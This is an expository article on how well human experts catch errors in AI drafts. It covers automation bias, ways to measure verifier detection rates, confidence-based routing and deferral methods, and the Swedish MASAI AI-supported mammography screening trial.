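A misreading of this kind usually comes from caution. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets became rare, people could tell them from harmless objects about as well as before, but they needed much more evidence before reporting one. The shift was large, about 1.8 standard deviations, although smaller studies found bigger shifts and may have inflated the average. Professionals did not differ significantly from novices.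 The effect was stronger when people were told after every item whether they had been right, perhaps because they kept hearing that there had been nothing to find. Few verifiers get such constant feedback, so laboratory results may exaggerate the problem in offices and clinics.

A more accurate AI system lowers the error rate, p, but it may also lower the detection rate, d, because verifiers see errors less often. Suppose verifiers had time to check all 10,000 drafts properly. With an error rate of 5% and a detection rate of 80%, 100 errors would remain. Cutting the error rate to 2% should reduce that to 40. But if detection fell to 50% because errors had become so unusual, 100 would still remain, and patients or clients would be no better off.

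The evidence from mammography suggests that a loss this large is unlikely. If half of 1,000 cases are cancers, missing 12% of them leaves 60 undetected, but if only 1% are cancers, missing 30% leaves three. Far fewer errors get through in the second case, even though detection is worse. A better AI system should therefore still reduce the errors that remain after checking, though by less than its makers' accuracy figures suggest. All these experiments also involved searching images, which is a different task from reading a contract or an audit file.

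Some kinds of error may be even rarer than the overall error rate suggests. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a game in which players looked for 78 illegal items. They spotted 92% of targets that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. An AI system that errs in 2% of drafts may make dozens of different mistakes, each about as rare as the items players usually missed. A verifier who watches for wrong dates may still overlook the one draft in a thousand that confuses two patients.

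### Experts who see the AI's answer first

Unlike a radiologist in the mammography experiment, who began with an image and no suggested answer, someone checking an AI draft starts with the AI's conclusion, which makes automation bias possible.

Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026), in *Automation bias in action*, tested how AI affected ten readers from the NHS breast screening programme, who had a median of 14 years' experience. Each reader interpreted 60 mammograms without AI. Six weeks later they read the same cases with a commercial AI tool that marked suspicious areas, while cameras tracked their eyes. The set deliberately included 14 cancers that the AI had missed. The readers found a median of 71% of those cancers without AI and 39% with it. Their eyes also paused slightly less often on these images with the tool.

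False alarms did less harm. On 14 normal mammograms that the AI had wrongly marked, the share that readers correctly cleared rose from 21% to 39%. A reader can look at a mark and dismiss it, but nothing on the screen points to a cancer the tool has overlooked. Written work is probably similar, because a verifier can look up a citation in the draft but has to think of one that is missing.

The study had only ten readers, and the AI was wrong in 28 of the 60 cases, far more often than a usable product would be. *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, an article on the radiology news site AuntMinnie, calls the work a pilot study. The researchers suggest tuning such tools to miss fewer cancers without adding more marks, because readers took a median of 34 seconds over images with four or more marks and 25 seconds over those with none.

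A team led by Filippo Pesapane in Milan tested whether it matters if radiologists see an AI's rating before or after making their own decision. According to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists*, six breast radiologists read 200 mammograms, and the researchers secretly shifted 30% of the AI's ratings by one category. When the radiologists saw a wrong rating before deciding, they followed it in 36% of cases. When they decided first, they changed a correct reading to match the wrong rating in 34% of cases, so the order made little difference in this experiment. Heatmaps showing which part of the image had influenced the AI roughly halved both rates, but they came in the last of three rounds, when the radiologists had had more practice with the system.

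Experience helps, but not enough to make a senior expert's check a reliable safeguard. The most experienced readers in Milan followed the wrong rating in 30% of cases and the least experienced in 42%, although each group had only two people. An earlier experiment by Dratsch and colleagues found a similar pattern among 27 radiologists (RSNA, 2023). They first saw ten correct suggestions, which built up their trust, and then 40 more, of which 12 were wrong. *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, reports that very experienced readers rated 82% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 46% when it was wrong. Inexperienced readers fell from 80% to 20%. The suggestions were only presented as coming from an AI product, so the figures show how people respond to advice they believe comes from a machine.

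Researchers first described this phenomenon in aviation, long before medical AI. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* (2026) cites flight-simulator studies in which pilots made errors about 55% of the time when the automation was wrong, even though their instruments showed the correct readings.

A language model's text may be more persuasive than a mark on an image because it also gives reasons. In a trial that NEJM Clinician summarises, 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI worked through six invented cases. They could choose whether to consult ChatGPT, and about 70% did. Despite the training and the freedom to ignore ChatGPT, physicians whose version contained deliberate, clinically significant errors reasoned significantly worse than those who got error-free advice.

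Warnings attached to individual answers seem to work better. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) gave 72 AI-trained physicians six cases in which half of ChatGPT's recommendations were wrong. One group also saw the model's general accuracy on a benchmark and a traffic light for each answer, based on the average rating from three other language models. That group scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). Because the trial tested the two warnings together, it does not show how much each contributed. A green light on a wrong answer could also make physicians more likely to accept it.

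Automation bias can also affect what an expert does after reaching the right conclusion. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* found that 20 radiology residents in a simulation changed the patient's management to follow a wrong AI estimate in 19.4% of the cases they had categorised correctly. A check of the diagnosis alone would count those cases as successes.

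### When checking improves on the AI alone

A check can also do harm, because people reject some correct answers. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) gave each of 192 non-expert online participants four two-choice questions, one each on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. Participants answered alone, questioned an older OpenAI model for as long as they liked, and then answered again. They knew the model was usually but not always right. It was right on exactly three of each person's four questions.

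The participants got 55% of the questions right on their own and 71% after talking to the model, but they would have got 75% by accepting all of its answers. They ended up right on 72 of the 192 questions the model got wrong, a detection rate of about 38%. The totals imply that they also ended up wrong on roughly 100 of the 576 it got right, which more than offset those gains.

For a check to improve on the AI alone, the errors it corrects must outnumber the sound outputs it spoils:

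p × d > (1 − p) × f,

where f is the share of checked sound outputs that the verifier wrongly changes. If the AI errs in 25% of outputs and the verifier finds 80% of the errors, f can be as high as 27%. If the AI errs in only 2%, f has to stay below 1.6%. Verifiers of a very accurate system must therefore be very sure before they overrule it.

The condition assumes that both mistakes do equal harm and that the verifier's decision is final, but in many regulated settings neither is true. If a missed error does ten times as much harm as a spoiled draft, f can reach 16% in the 2% case. In breast screening, a false alarm normally leads to another test, so clinics can tolerate many of them. The Boston radiologists flagged 20% of the normal mammograms slipped into their workload. That rate would be far too high for a lawyer whose objections went straight into the final contract.

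Recchia and colleagues tried to counter people's tendency to look for evidence that supports what they already believe. Before the conversation, they showed half the participants the model's best arguments for both answers. These participants moved less towards the model's answer and did better when it was wrong, but they were not significantly more accurate overall. In a second experiment, participants researched long AI answers online and became more confident in them, even when the answers were incorrect. A reviewer who can look things up may therefore still miss errors if they mostly find support for the draft.

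Experts can do better if they know something the AI doesn't. Recchia and colleagues describe a review by Vaccaro and others of 106 experiments published between 2020 and 2023. On average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two alone. The combination usually beat both when the people were better than the AI, but usually did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. Combining them also tended to reduce accuracy on decisions but improve creative work.

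An earlier experiment by Bowman and colleagues was more encouraging: people working with a language model did better on difficult questions than either did alone. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the data and found that, on factual questions, people who questioned the model at length did worse than those who didn't. They suspect that participants gave their own answer when they knew it and otherwise accepted the model's. That strategy helps only when people know things the model does not, so its advantage shrinks as models learn more.

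Experts in regulated work still have many advantages of this kind. In the MRI example, the clinician had a record that the software did not have. Once the software can read such records too, the clinician may have little to add to that part of the decision.

Other studies show that radiologists are more accurate when the AI's advice is good. In the Milan experiment, accuracy on cases with unaltered ratings rose from 86.2% without AI to 90.1% with AI and heatmaps. *Eye tracking as a tool to quantify the effects of CAD display* cites a mammography study by Gommers and colleagues in which AI support made readers more accurate. With AI support, the readers looked longer at the areas with lesions and covered less of the rest of the breast. This is efficient when the AI marks the right place, but it may also help explain why the NHS readers missed cancers that the AI failed to mark.

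People with the scarcest skills may gain the least from AI help. AuntMinnie's *AI diagnostic aid helps novice MRI readers, but experts not so much* reports that a language model helped inexperienced readers of brain scans most and expert neuroradiologists only marginally. But the model gave better answers when it worked from an expert's description of the scan. An expert may therefore contribute more by describing the case well at the start than by approving the conclusion.

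The format of a model's advice also affects how well experts judge it. *LLM reasoning format shapes radiology accuracy* (Spitzer et al., 2026) compared formats for a language model's explanations to radiologists. Step-by-step reasoning gave the highest accuracy and helped radiologists judge when to rely on the model. A list of possible diagnoses, the format doctors know best, made them more likely to follow wrong suggestions. Step-by-step reasoning may give an expert more places to spot a mistake.

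Automation bias may also be weaker in ordinary practice than in experiments full of planted errors. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a randomised trial in real clinics, looked for signs that doctors had copied a chatbot's assessments. A statistical classifier did barely better than chance at distinguishing the notes of doctors who had used the chatbot from those of doctors who hadn't. This is good evidence against wholesale copying but weaker evidence about rare errors, because a doctor could adopt one wrong diagnosis in a hundred without changing the general character of the notes.

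### Measuring the detection rate

Because d varies so much with time, rarity and the way AI presents its answer, an organisation has to measure d for its own verifiers rather than assume that a figure from a published experiment applies to them.

The best-known method is Threat Image Projection, which many countries require in airport security. It inserts pictures of guns or explosives into the X-ray images of real bags. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, explain that a screener who spots one of these pictures learns at once that it was a test. A screener whose monthly score falls below the standard has to take extra training. The share of inserted pictures that screeners find is a direct estimate of d.

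The Boston mammography experiment applied the same idea to doctors. The researchers gave each old case a fictitious name and history, blocked it from the official record, and told radiologists it was a test only if they tried to file an abnormal report. Seeding errors in AI drafts would require similar care, because someone would have to remove each error before the document reached a patient or a court, even if the verifier approved it.

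A useful estimate also needs many seeded cases. Finding 35 of 50 cancers gives a detection rate of 70%, but with so few cases the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 56% to 81%. The 100 test cases in Boston give some information about the department, but each radiologist saw only about eight of them, which is far too few to assess any one doctor.

The choice of seeds matters even more. Becker and colleagues had students search for a T or an O among other letters and inserted extra targets at intervals, with feedback. The extra targets made the students better at finding real ones, but only those of the same kind. When every extra target was a T, the students became no better at finding an O. Eye tracking suggested they looked first at shapes similar to the targets they had been seeing. An organisation that always seeds wrong dates may therefore train its verifiers to find wrong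 dates and record an excellent detection rate, without learning whether they would notice a missing diagnosis. Seeds should be varied and drawn from mistakes the AI has actually made.

Seeding can thus raise d while measuring it, but other methods may raise it just as much. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* reports that, in one comparison, inserting catch trials did not improve sensitivity over having two people read each case.

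Independent double reading can also measure detection rates. Suppose two verifiers separately check the same 2,000 drafts. The first finds 32 errors, the second finds 30, and 24 appear on both lists. The first verifier caught 24 of the 30 errors that the second found, so the first verifier's detection rate is about 80%. By the same reasoning, the second verifier's rate is 24 out of 32, or 75%. The estimated total is 32 × 30 ÷ 24 = 40 errors, of which the two together found 38.

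This works only if an error that one verifier misses is no harder than average for the other to find. If the drafts contained ten more errors too subtle for either to find, the two lists would be the same, but the first verifier's true detection rate would be 32 out of 50, or 64%. Two people who read the same persuasive AI draft are likely to miss the same errors. The second verifier can avoid some of this by working from the original evidence without seeing the draft, but that takes longer.

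Organisations can also check a judgement against what happens later. Mammography researchers often confirm a normal result by checking that no cancer has appeared two or three years later, and they re-examine old scans after a patient falls ill. Hindsight makes these re-examinations less objective. Evans and colleagues report that estimates of how many cancers radiologists had missed range from 10% to 35%, depending partly on whether the reviewer knows that cancer appeared later. Follow-up is also slow, and some errors never come to light. A patient who was wrongly refused a scan may recover, or pay for one privately, without the health plan learning of its clinician's mistake.

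Most organisations already have an override rate, the share of AI outputs that reviewers change. It takes less effort to obtain than seeding, double reading or follow-up, but it cannot replace them because it doesn't show how many errors reviewers missed. Suppose reviewers check all 10,000 drafts and correct 160. If the AI made 200 errors, they found 80% and missed 40. If it made 800, they found 20% and missed 640. The override rate is 1.6% in both cases. Naito expresses the same point in symbols, writing that an institution observes and responds to only V × p × d errors.

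Changes in the override rate are hard to interpret. The rate may fall because the AI has improved or because reviewers have stopped reading its drafts. It may rise because reviewers have become more alert or because they are rewriting sound drafts to suit their own taste. An approval log shows even less, since it records only that someone with the right licence approved a draft, not whether they read it.

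Review times are more informative, but they can't prove that anyone read a file. An average of 1.2 seconds proves that nobody did, but an average of fifteen minutes may only mean that clinicians left records open while doing something else.

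## Routing outputs to the right expert

A random 40% of the drafts contains about 40% of the errors. If the organisation could tell which drafts were most likely to be wrong, its verifiers could spend their 400 hours on those instead. Suppose the riskiest 40% of drafts contain 160 of the 200 errors, rather than the 80 expected in a random selection. The verifiers would find 80% of those 160 errors, or 128, leaving 72 errors instead of 136.

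In general, if r is the share of all errors that lie in the checked drafts, the residual errors are

V × p × (1 − r × d).

Under random checking, r equals the coverage, q, which gives the earlier formula. In this example, each ten-percentage-point increase in r catches 16 more errors. Even a perfect router would leave 40 errors, because the verifiers miss a fifth of those in the drafts they check. Routing may also lower that miss rate slightly, because people miss a smaller share of errors when errors are more common, and errors make up 4% of the riskiest drafts but only 2% of a random batch.

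For each draft, the AI system supplies an answer and a signal of how likely that answer is to be right. The software compares the expected cost of releasing a wrong answer with the cost of a review, then either releases the draft or puts it in an expert's queue. This assumes that the law lets some drafts go out unsigned. At the health plan, a clinician must decide every refusal, so routing can only determine which clinician reads a refusal and how soon.

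### From a fixed threshold to a choice of expert

The simplest rule is a fixed confidence threshold. Suppose a wrong answer costs the organisation 500 and a review costs 40. If an answer has a probability h of being right, releasing it unchecked costs 500 × (1 − h) on average. A review is worthwhile when that exceeds 40, which happens whenever h is below

1 − 40 ÷ 500 = 92%.

An answer that is 90% likely to be right has an expected error cost of 50, so the software sends it to an expert. At 95%, the expected cost is 25, so the software releases it.

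The rule needs a number for h. Software can read the probability that a language model assigned to the words of its answer, or ask the model to state its confidence. It can also ask the model the same question many times and count how often the answers agree. None of these numbers is a measured accuracy, so the organisation has to compare them with real outcomes before treating them as probabilities.

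A fixed threshold also doesn't adjust to the number of experts on duty. In Yorke's test on parliamentary questions, the number of referrals varied widely under a single cut-off. *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026) describes a similar problem with AI judges that pass uncertain items to a stronger AI model. When thresholds tuned on some benchmarks were applied to another, the judges escalated between 33% and 100% of items. At those rates, 10,000 drafts a month would require between 3,300 and 10,000 reviews, from verifiers who have time for 4,000. The organisation could instead rank the drafts and always send the riskiest 4,000. That fixes the workload, but the quality of the released drafts varies from month to month.

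Both versions assume that the expert will do better than the machine on the drafts that reach the queue. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) found the opposite on the questions where an AI model was least confident. People working alone got 28.4% of them right, and the model got 37.7%. The participants were recruited online and the questions included graduate-level science, so a verifier working in a familiar field should do better. But questions that a model answers with low confidence are often hard for everyone.

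A learning-to-defer system also estimates when the human would be wrong. For each case, it compares the AI's chance of being right with each expert's and assigns the case to whichever is most likely to be right. If the AI has a 70% chance and the available expert 60%, the case stays with the AI, even though a fixed threshold of 92% would have sent it for review.

Alves, Leitão and colleagues (2024), in *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints*, trace thresholds of this kind back to 1970 and "learning to defer" back to 2018. They object that most versions ignore workload, so if one expert is better than all the others at everything, the best rule sends that person every case. Their method, designed for bank fraud, adds daily workload limits.

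The routing method starts with a model that estimates how likely an application is to be fraudulent. A second model estimates how likely each analyst is to judge that application correctly. This second model learns from past decisions and needs only one analyst's decision per case, because analysts in a real team seldom judge the same case. It covers the whole team, so it can use every analyst's history to learn what makes an application difficult. Both models give more weight to expensive mistakes. In the central scenario, turning away a genuine customer costs about 6% as much as letting a fraudster in.

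A solver then assigns a whole batch of cases together, such as one day's work. It uses constraint programming, which searches for combinations that satisfy fixed rules. Each case must go to exactly one decision-maker, and no analyst may exceed that day's limit. Within those rules, the solver looks for the assignment with the most expected correct decisions, adjusted for cost. Only this stage uses the limits, so a manager can change them when someone is ill without retraining either model.

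Assigning cases as a batch can produce more correct decisions than assigning them one at a time, because the best expert for one case may be needed more on another. Suppose two analysts each have time for one of two cases. Analyst A has a 95% chance of judging the first correctly and a 90% chance for the second, while analyst B's chances are 90% and 60%. A system that takes the cases in order gives the first to A and the second to B, for an average of 1.55 correct decisions. Swapping the assignments raises the average to 1.80.

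Alves and colleagues tested the method on synthetic bank-account applications modelled on real ones, of which 1.1% were fraudulent. An alert system flagged suspicious applications, and the method divided these among nine simulated analysts and the AI classifier. Across six scenarios with different numbers of alerts and different costs, it reduced misclassification cost by an average of 8.4%. It did significantly better than an earlier form of learning to defer in five scenarios, and the result in the sixth was inconclusive. The published costs imply a reduction of between about 1% and 19% compared with random assignment.

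These savings are in errors rather than hours, because each analyst and the classifier received roughly a tenth of the alerts whichever method assigned them. The gain came entirely from matching cases to people. The analysts were also simulated, and their errors followed a formula based on features of the application, which a model can learn more easily than a tired person's lapses. Even so, in two of the six scenarios, including the inconclusive one, the model did no better than chance at ranking how likely the analysts were to be right.

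Training a router can also use up much of the time it is supposed to save. Standard methods need every expert's answer to every training example. For nine verifiers and 3,000 past drafts at six minutes each, that comes to 2,700 hours, or nearly seven months of the organisation's capacity. *Budgeted Multiple-Expert Deferral* (DeSalvo, Mohri and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that consults at most one expert per example, mainly when the routing rules still under consideration disagree. It matched the accuracy of the standard approach with fewer than 40% of the expert queries.

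Some methods train the classifier to specialise in the cases it will keep. Alves and colleagues advise against this. If several experts are away, the classifier has to decide the difficult cases its designers meant for people.

### Taking the queue into account

*To Defer or Not to Defer?* (Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues, 2026) includes a cost for waiting, which a daily limit leaves out because it treats an expert's hours as either free or full. In the paper's model, answers arrive one at a time, each with a confidence level, and every deferred answer joins a queue of limited length. The organisation pays for each review, each wrong answer it releases, and each period an item spends in the queue.

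The best policy is to defer an answer when

error cost × (1 − h) > review cost + congestion cost.

The congestion cost is the expected increase in future costs from adding one more item to the queue. The software calculates it by working backwards from the end of the period, using the rate at which answers arrive and the speed at which experts clear them. It rises as the queue grows, because a new item adds to the wait and leaves less room for later ones. Rearranging the condition gives the threshold:

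defer if h < 1 − (review cost + congestion cost) ÷ error cost.

With the earlier figures and no congestion, the threshold is again 92%. If the queue is long enough that one more item adds 60 in congestion costs, the threshold drops to 1 − (40 + 60) ÷ 500 = 80%. An answer with an 85% chance of being right has an expected error cost of 75, so it goes to an expert when there is no congestion and deferral costs 40, but is used without expert review when congestion raises the deferral cost to 100.

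That minimises total cost, but the scrutiny a patient's case receives then depends on how many other cases came in that day. A regulator could reasonably reject this for serious decisions, although Naito's defence of published limits on submissions also applies to a written threshold.

The policy depends on h, the accuracy at each confidence level. At the start h is unknown, and the only way to estimate it is to have experts review answers, because no one records whether an unreviewed answer was right. Suppose experts review the first three answers at some confidence level and all three are correct. A system that uses this average as its estimate will put accuracy at 100% and release every later answer at that level without review. If the true accuracy is 70%, the estimate will never be corrected, because experts will see no more answers at that level.

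The method of Saketos and colleagues first treats the accuracy at every level as zero, then uses the lowest value reasonably consistent with the reviews so far. It keeps its estimates low because an estimate that is too low sends more answers to experts, whose verdicts correct it, while one that is too high stops the reviews that would expose the error.

The formula gives very cautious estimates. In a run of 100,000 answers, if experts review ten answers at one confidence level and find them all correct, the formula estimates that level's accuracy at only 25%. The estimate rises to 87% after a hundred reviews without an error and passes 92% after 168. At six minutes a review, 168 reviews take about 17 hours of expert time for one confidence level.

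Saketos and colleagues tested the method in simulations with small open models, using questions from mathematics and medical exams. In the main tests, the experts could review about 35 answers for every 100 questions. On 100,000 medical questions with the largest model, the method fell short of an ideal policy with full knowledge of the model's accuracy by the equivalent of about 100 wrong answers. The shortfall was 2,237 for a version that relied on the averages so far, 2,579 for one that took the model's confidence at face value, and 7,611 for one that ignored the queue. Results from relying on the averages also varied widely. On one set of mathematics questions, the shortfall ranged from 11 to 10,658 depending on how the early reviews turned out.

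In the model, experts are always right, but the evidence on expert checks shows otherwise. If verifiers find only 80% of errors, a review prevents only 80% of the expected loss, and the threshold on a quiet day falls from 92% to 1 − 40 ÷ (0.8 × 500) = 90%. Missed errors also corrupt the feedback, because the system counts them as correct answers. Answers at a confidence level where 90% are right will look 92% accurate, which is just enough for the original rule to release them.

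The model also assumes that accuracy at each level never changes. Once the software releases every output at a level, it gets no more feedback on that level, so only random audits of released outputs would reveal a later decline.

### How many errors the riskiest outputs contain

The fall from 136 errors to 72 depends on the riskiest 40% of drafts containing 80% of the errors. Several recent experiments indicate how realistic that assumption is.

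In *Evidence sufficiency assessment enables cost-effective review allocation in on-premise clinical AI agents*, Qiu, Sun and colleagues (2026) used a model small enough to run on a hospital's own computers to take a patient's history, order tests and propose a diagnosis. The software then hid the diagnosis and the reasoning, and had the same model rate on a five-level scale whether the evidence was enough to support any diagnosis. Hiding the reasoning prevents a plausible explanation from raising the score. The half of cases with the highest scores would go through automatically, and clinicians would review the rest.

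In a set of 551 cases covering seven common acute conditions, the half selected for review contained 85 of the 88 misdiagnoses. The model's stated confidence was much harder to use because more than 60% of cases had a confidence of either 1.0 or 0.95, so picking out the top half meant choosing at random among tied cases.

The same method did badly on 274 cases from nine groups of specialties. Only 55% of the diagnoses it accepted automatically were correct, and the half set aside for review contained 57% of the errors, compared with the 50% expected in a random half. Larger models raised the accuracy of the accepted half to 81% and 86%, still below the 95% that Qiu and colleagues required.

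Disagreement between AI systems is another possible signal. *EviSearch* (Ahuja, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) used two AI agents to extract results from clinical trial reports. One agent read each report in full, while the other saw only the pages it found by searching, so their mistakes were less likely to coincide. The software sent an entry to a reviewer mainly when the two disagreed. About 27% of the entries it sent were wrong.

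Disagreement between systems is less useful when they share blind spots. Yorke ran eight set-ups of one model, and all eight gave the same label to 908 of 1,199 parliamentary questions. On 191 of those, that label differed from the human coders', so a reviewer who looked only at questions where the set-ups disagreed would have missed them.

The table compares these results with the assumption. Several of the shares follow by arithmetic from the published figures.

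| Work | How the software chose outputs for review | Share chosen | Share of errors they held |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illustrative case | Assumed | 40% | 80% |
| Common acute conditions | Evidence score | 50% | 97% |
| Acute abdominal pain | Evidence score | 50% | 91% |
| Cases across specialties | Evidence score | 50% | 57% |
| Clinical-trial data | Mainly disagreement between agents | 16% | 40% |
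| Clinical-trial data | The same, plus entries both agents left empty | 63% | About 76% |
| Parliamentary questions | Disagreement between eight set-ups | 24% | About 48% |
| Parliamentary questions | Confidence below 0.99, default set-up | 36% | About 65% |

In every row, the chosen outputs contained more than their share of the errors. The assumption that the riskiest 40% of drafts contain 80% of the errors looks attainable for a narrow set of familiar conditions, but too optimistic for the trial data and the mixed specialties. If those drafts contained only 60% of the errors, 104 errors would remain instead of 72, still fewer than the 136 left by random checking.

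All the systems in the table were also wrong far more often than the 2% in the illustrative case. A very accurate system's remaining errors may be the ones that look most like its correct answers, which would make them harder to rank.

### When confidence misleads

A confidence score is well calibrated if answers given with 90% confidence are right about 90% of the time. *When Confidence Fails* (2026) notes that modern AI models tend to be overconfident, and calls wrong medical advice delivered with high certainty "confident failure". A router that relies on confidence scores would send such an answer out unchecked.

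In a legal example from *Commit or Abstain?* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna had to match passages with holdings, the rules that court decisions establish. When none of the options was correct, it still picked one in 60% of cases, with an average stated confidence of 91%. Rejecting answers below a cut-off of 90% removed many of the wrong picks, but finding the right cut-off required questions with known answers. Agreement among repeated answers can also mislead. Saketos and colleagues tested two models on medical exam questions and found that when all 20 of a model's answers agreed, the larger model was right only 79% of the time and the smaller one 68%.

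A confidence score can be almost useless on one task and informative on another. *Evaluating Decision Models for Text Annotation in Computational Social Science* (2026) describes a task about empathy in which a model was at least 90% confident on 78% of the items but right on only 38% of those. On most of the other tasks, more confident answers were more likely to be right. This ranking is enough for an organisation that sends a fixed number of the riskiest drafts to its experts, but the cost-based threshold also requires the scores themselves to be accurate.

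Good calibration on average can hide poor calibration for a particular group. Suppose the system gives 1,000 drafts a confidence of 98%, and 980 of them are right. If 950 of the drafts concern a common disease and are 99.5% accurate, and 50 concern a rare one and are 70% accurate, overall accuracy still matches the stated confidence. But about 15 of the 20 errors are in the 50 rare-disease drafts, and the router releases these errors. *OmniMed-Jev* (2026) cites research in which such uneven calibration made deferral harmful for under-represented conditions.

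The mix of cases can also change after an organisation has chosen its threshold. Qiu and colleagues tested this with the records of 181 liver-cancer patients. With complete records, 98.9% of the automatically accepted diagnoses were correct, and all of them were cases of the more common cancer type. This share fell to 94.5% without the radiologists' written conclusions and to 84.6% without any imaging results. In a larger group that included more patients with the rarer type, it was 88.3% even with complete records. Running the model five times did not solve the problem, because it often repeated the same wrong diagnosis.

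The proposed remedy is to test the router on local cases before it releases anything. The hospital collects between 120 and 300 cases with known diagnoses, sets the threshold to accept the top half, and calculates a cautious lower estimate of accuracy among the accepted cases. If that estimate is below the 95% target, the hospital tries running the model five times and comparing the results, which takes more computation. If that fails too, clinicians review everything. In 200 simulated trials on the common acute conditions, the procedure never approved a router that then missed the target. On acute abdominal pain, it approved such a router in seven of 200 trials. On the mixed specialties, it sent every case to clinicians, even with the target lowered to 90%.

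The target would be too low for the organisation in the illustrative case, whose drafts are 98% accurate before anyone checks them. Higher targets need many more test cases. When Qiu and colleagues raised theirs to 98%, the procedure refused automatic release in more than 85% of trials on both sets of acute cases. To certify 99% accuracy by the same formula, the hospital would need at least 268 accepted cases with no errors.

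Routing may improve accuracy very little when the signal it relies on is poor. Xu and colleagues combined an AI model with people on 1,586 questions about subjects from general knowledge to detecting deception. The model was wrong and the people right on only 8.9% of the questions, and the model was about as confident in its wrong answers as in its right ones. Routing by confidence raised accuracy from 68.9% for the model alone to 69.3%. Licensed experts would presumably be right more often, but the router would still have to identify the cases where they were right and the model was wrong.

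### Experts who see only hard cases

A good router keeps easy drafts from reaching the experts, so their average check may take longer than the six minutes assumed in the illustrative case. Saketos and colleagues suggest that low-confidence answers may also be harder to review. If the riskiest drafts take nine minutes each, 400 hours cover about 2,670 of them instead of 4,000, and some of the benefit of routing is lost.

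Alves and colleagues point out that routing can make comparisons between experts unfair. A router may give the best analyst the hardest cases, raising that analyst's error rate while a weaker colleague's falls. A manager who compared the two rates would draw the wrong conclusion. Alves and colleagues suggest occasionally giving every expert some randomly chosen cases. These allow a fair comparison and provide the router with new data on people's strengths, which change over time.

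### Sending part of a document

An expert may not need to judge every part of a draft. *When Should Humans Step In?* (Tan, Sagan and colleagues, 2026) divides the review of a scientific paper into ten aspects, such as originality, clarity and the strength of the evidence. An AI model scores all ten, and a dispatching rule determines which ones a human should also judge.

The rule gives priority to aspects where human judgments vary in ways the AI's scores don't predict, and where that variation affects the overall verdict. The size of the gap between the AI's score and the human's is a poor guide. If the AI always scores clarity two points too high, subtracting two points fixes the error without asking a human. A human opinion on originality is worth much more if the AI gives nearly every paper the same score, because that score provides almost no information.

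For 3,408 papers submitted to a machine-learning conference, combining the AI's scores with human judgments on three aspects of each paper predicted the average reviewer score about as well as using human judgments on all ten aspects. The best three aspects were the same for every paper: evidence, originality and significance. Choosing aspects by how much the AI and human were expected to disagree did clearly worse. Human judgment was essential, since GPT-5-mini on its own recommended accepting 2,166 of the 2,246 papers that the conference had rejected.

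The study was retrospective, and no reviewer worked this way. Tan and colleagues used an AI model to extract the ten human judgments from existing reviews, then predicted the scores in those same reviews, which probably inflated the results. When they predicted other reviewers' scores instead, three aspects still gave 89% to 95% of the improvement that all ten human judgments would have given.

The rule never selected ethics. Fewer than 4% of reviews mentioned ethics, so it explained almost none of the variation in scores. A rule learned from past verdicts will tend to leave out rare problems, however serious. Tan and colleagues therefore recommend that institutions name aspects, such as safety or legal compliance, that a human must always judge. Requiring this for ethics added one human judgment per paper and hardly changed the accuracy of the predictions. They also recommend full human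 reviews of a random share of papers.

UK guidance on public services recommends testing the triggers that refer an AI output to a person. Yorke's experiment shows why the test has to check the accuracy of the outputs that are not referred, as well as the number that are. With the default set-up, the outputs that the rule would have released were 83.6% accurate, compared with 69.6% for all outputs. When the model reasoned before answering, the figures were 68.7% and 68.5%. In the second case, an organisation would have had a working review procedure that referred very few outputs and gave almost no protection.

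Tan and colleagues don't claim that their method saves time, because a reviewer has to read the paper no matter how many questions follow, just as the clinician in the MRI example has to read the record.

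## Sorting medical images by risk: the trial evidence

Most European breast screening programmes have two radiologists read every mammogram. A programme that sorts the images by risk can save expert time by dropping one of those readings for most women.

### Two readers for every mammogram

The two radiologists work independently. In Germany, if either finds something suspicious, the case goes to a consensus conference, where both readers and a head radiologist decide whether to recall the woman for further tests, such as an ultrasound scan (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025, *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*). In Norway in 2024, radiologists made 2,000 readings for every 1,000 women screened, but discussed only 72 cases. They recalled 32 women and found about six cancers (Hovda, Holen and Hofvind, 2026, *How much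 radiologist time can be saved by implementing AI*).

Double reading found only 70% to 72% of breast cancers in Germany between 2011 and 2016, according to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*. The rest were interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between a normal result and the next screening round. Screening researchers call the detection rate, d, "sensitivity". "Specificity" is the share of women without cancer whom the check correctly clears.

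### One reader instead of two in Sweden

The Swedish MASAI trial (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) tested whether one radiologist, rather than two, could safely read most women's mammograms. Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers at four sites randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard double reading or to reading with AI support. In the AI group, software gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10 and marked suspicious areas on the images. One radiologist read the examinations with low and intermediate scores, and two read those with the highest.

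About 90% of examinations went to a single reader, according to *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*. That makes 1,100 readings per 1,000 women instead of 2,000, a 45% reduction, close to the 44% measured in the trial.

The main result came in January 2026, after two years of follow-up. Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, report 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the control group. There were 82 and 93 interval cancers respectively, a difference that could easily be chance. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio between the two rates runs from 0.65 to 1.18, which includes both a large fall and a modest rise. The trial therefore did not establish the 12% reduction announced in ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer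 aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026).

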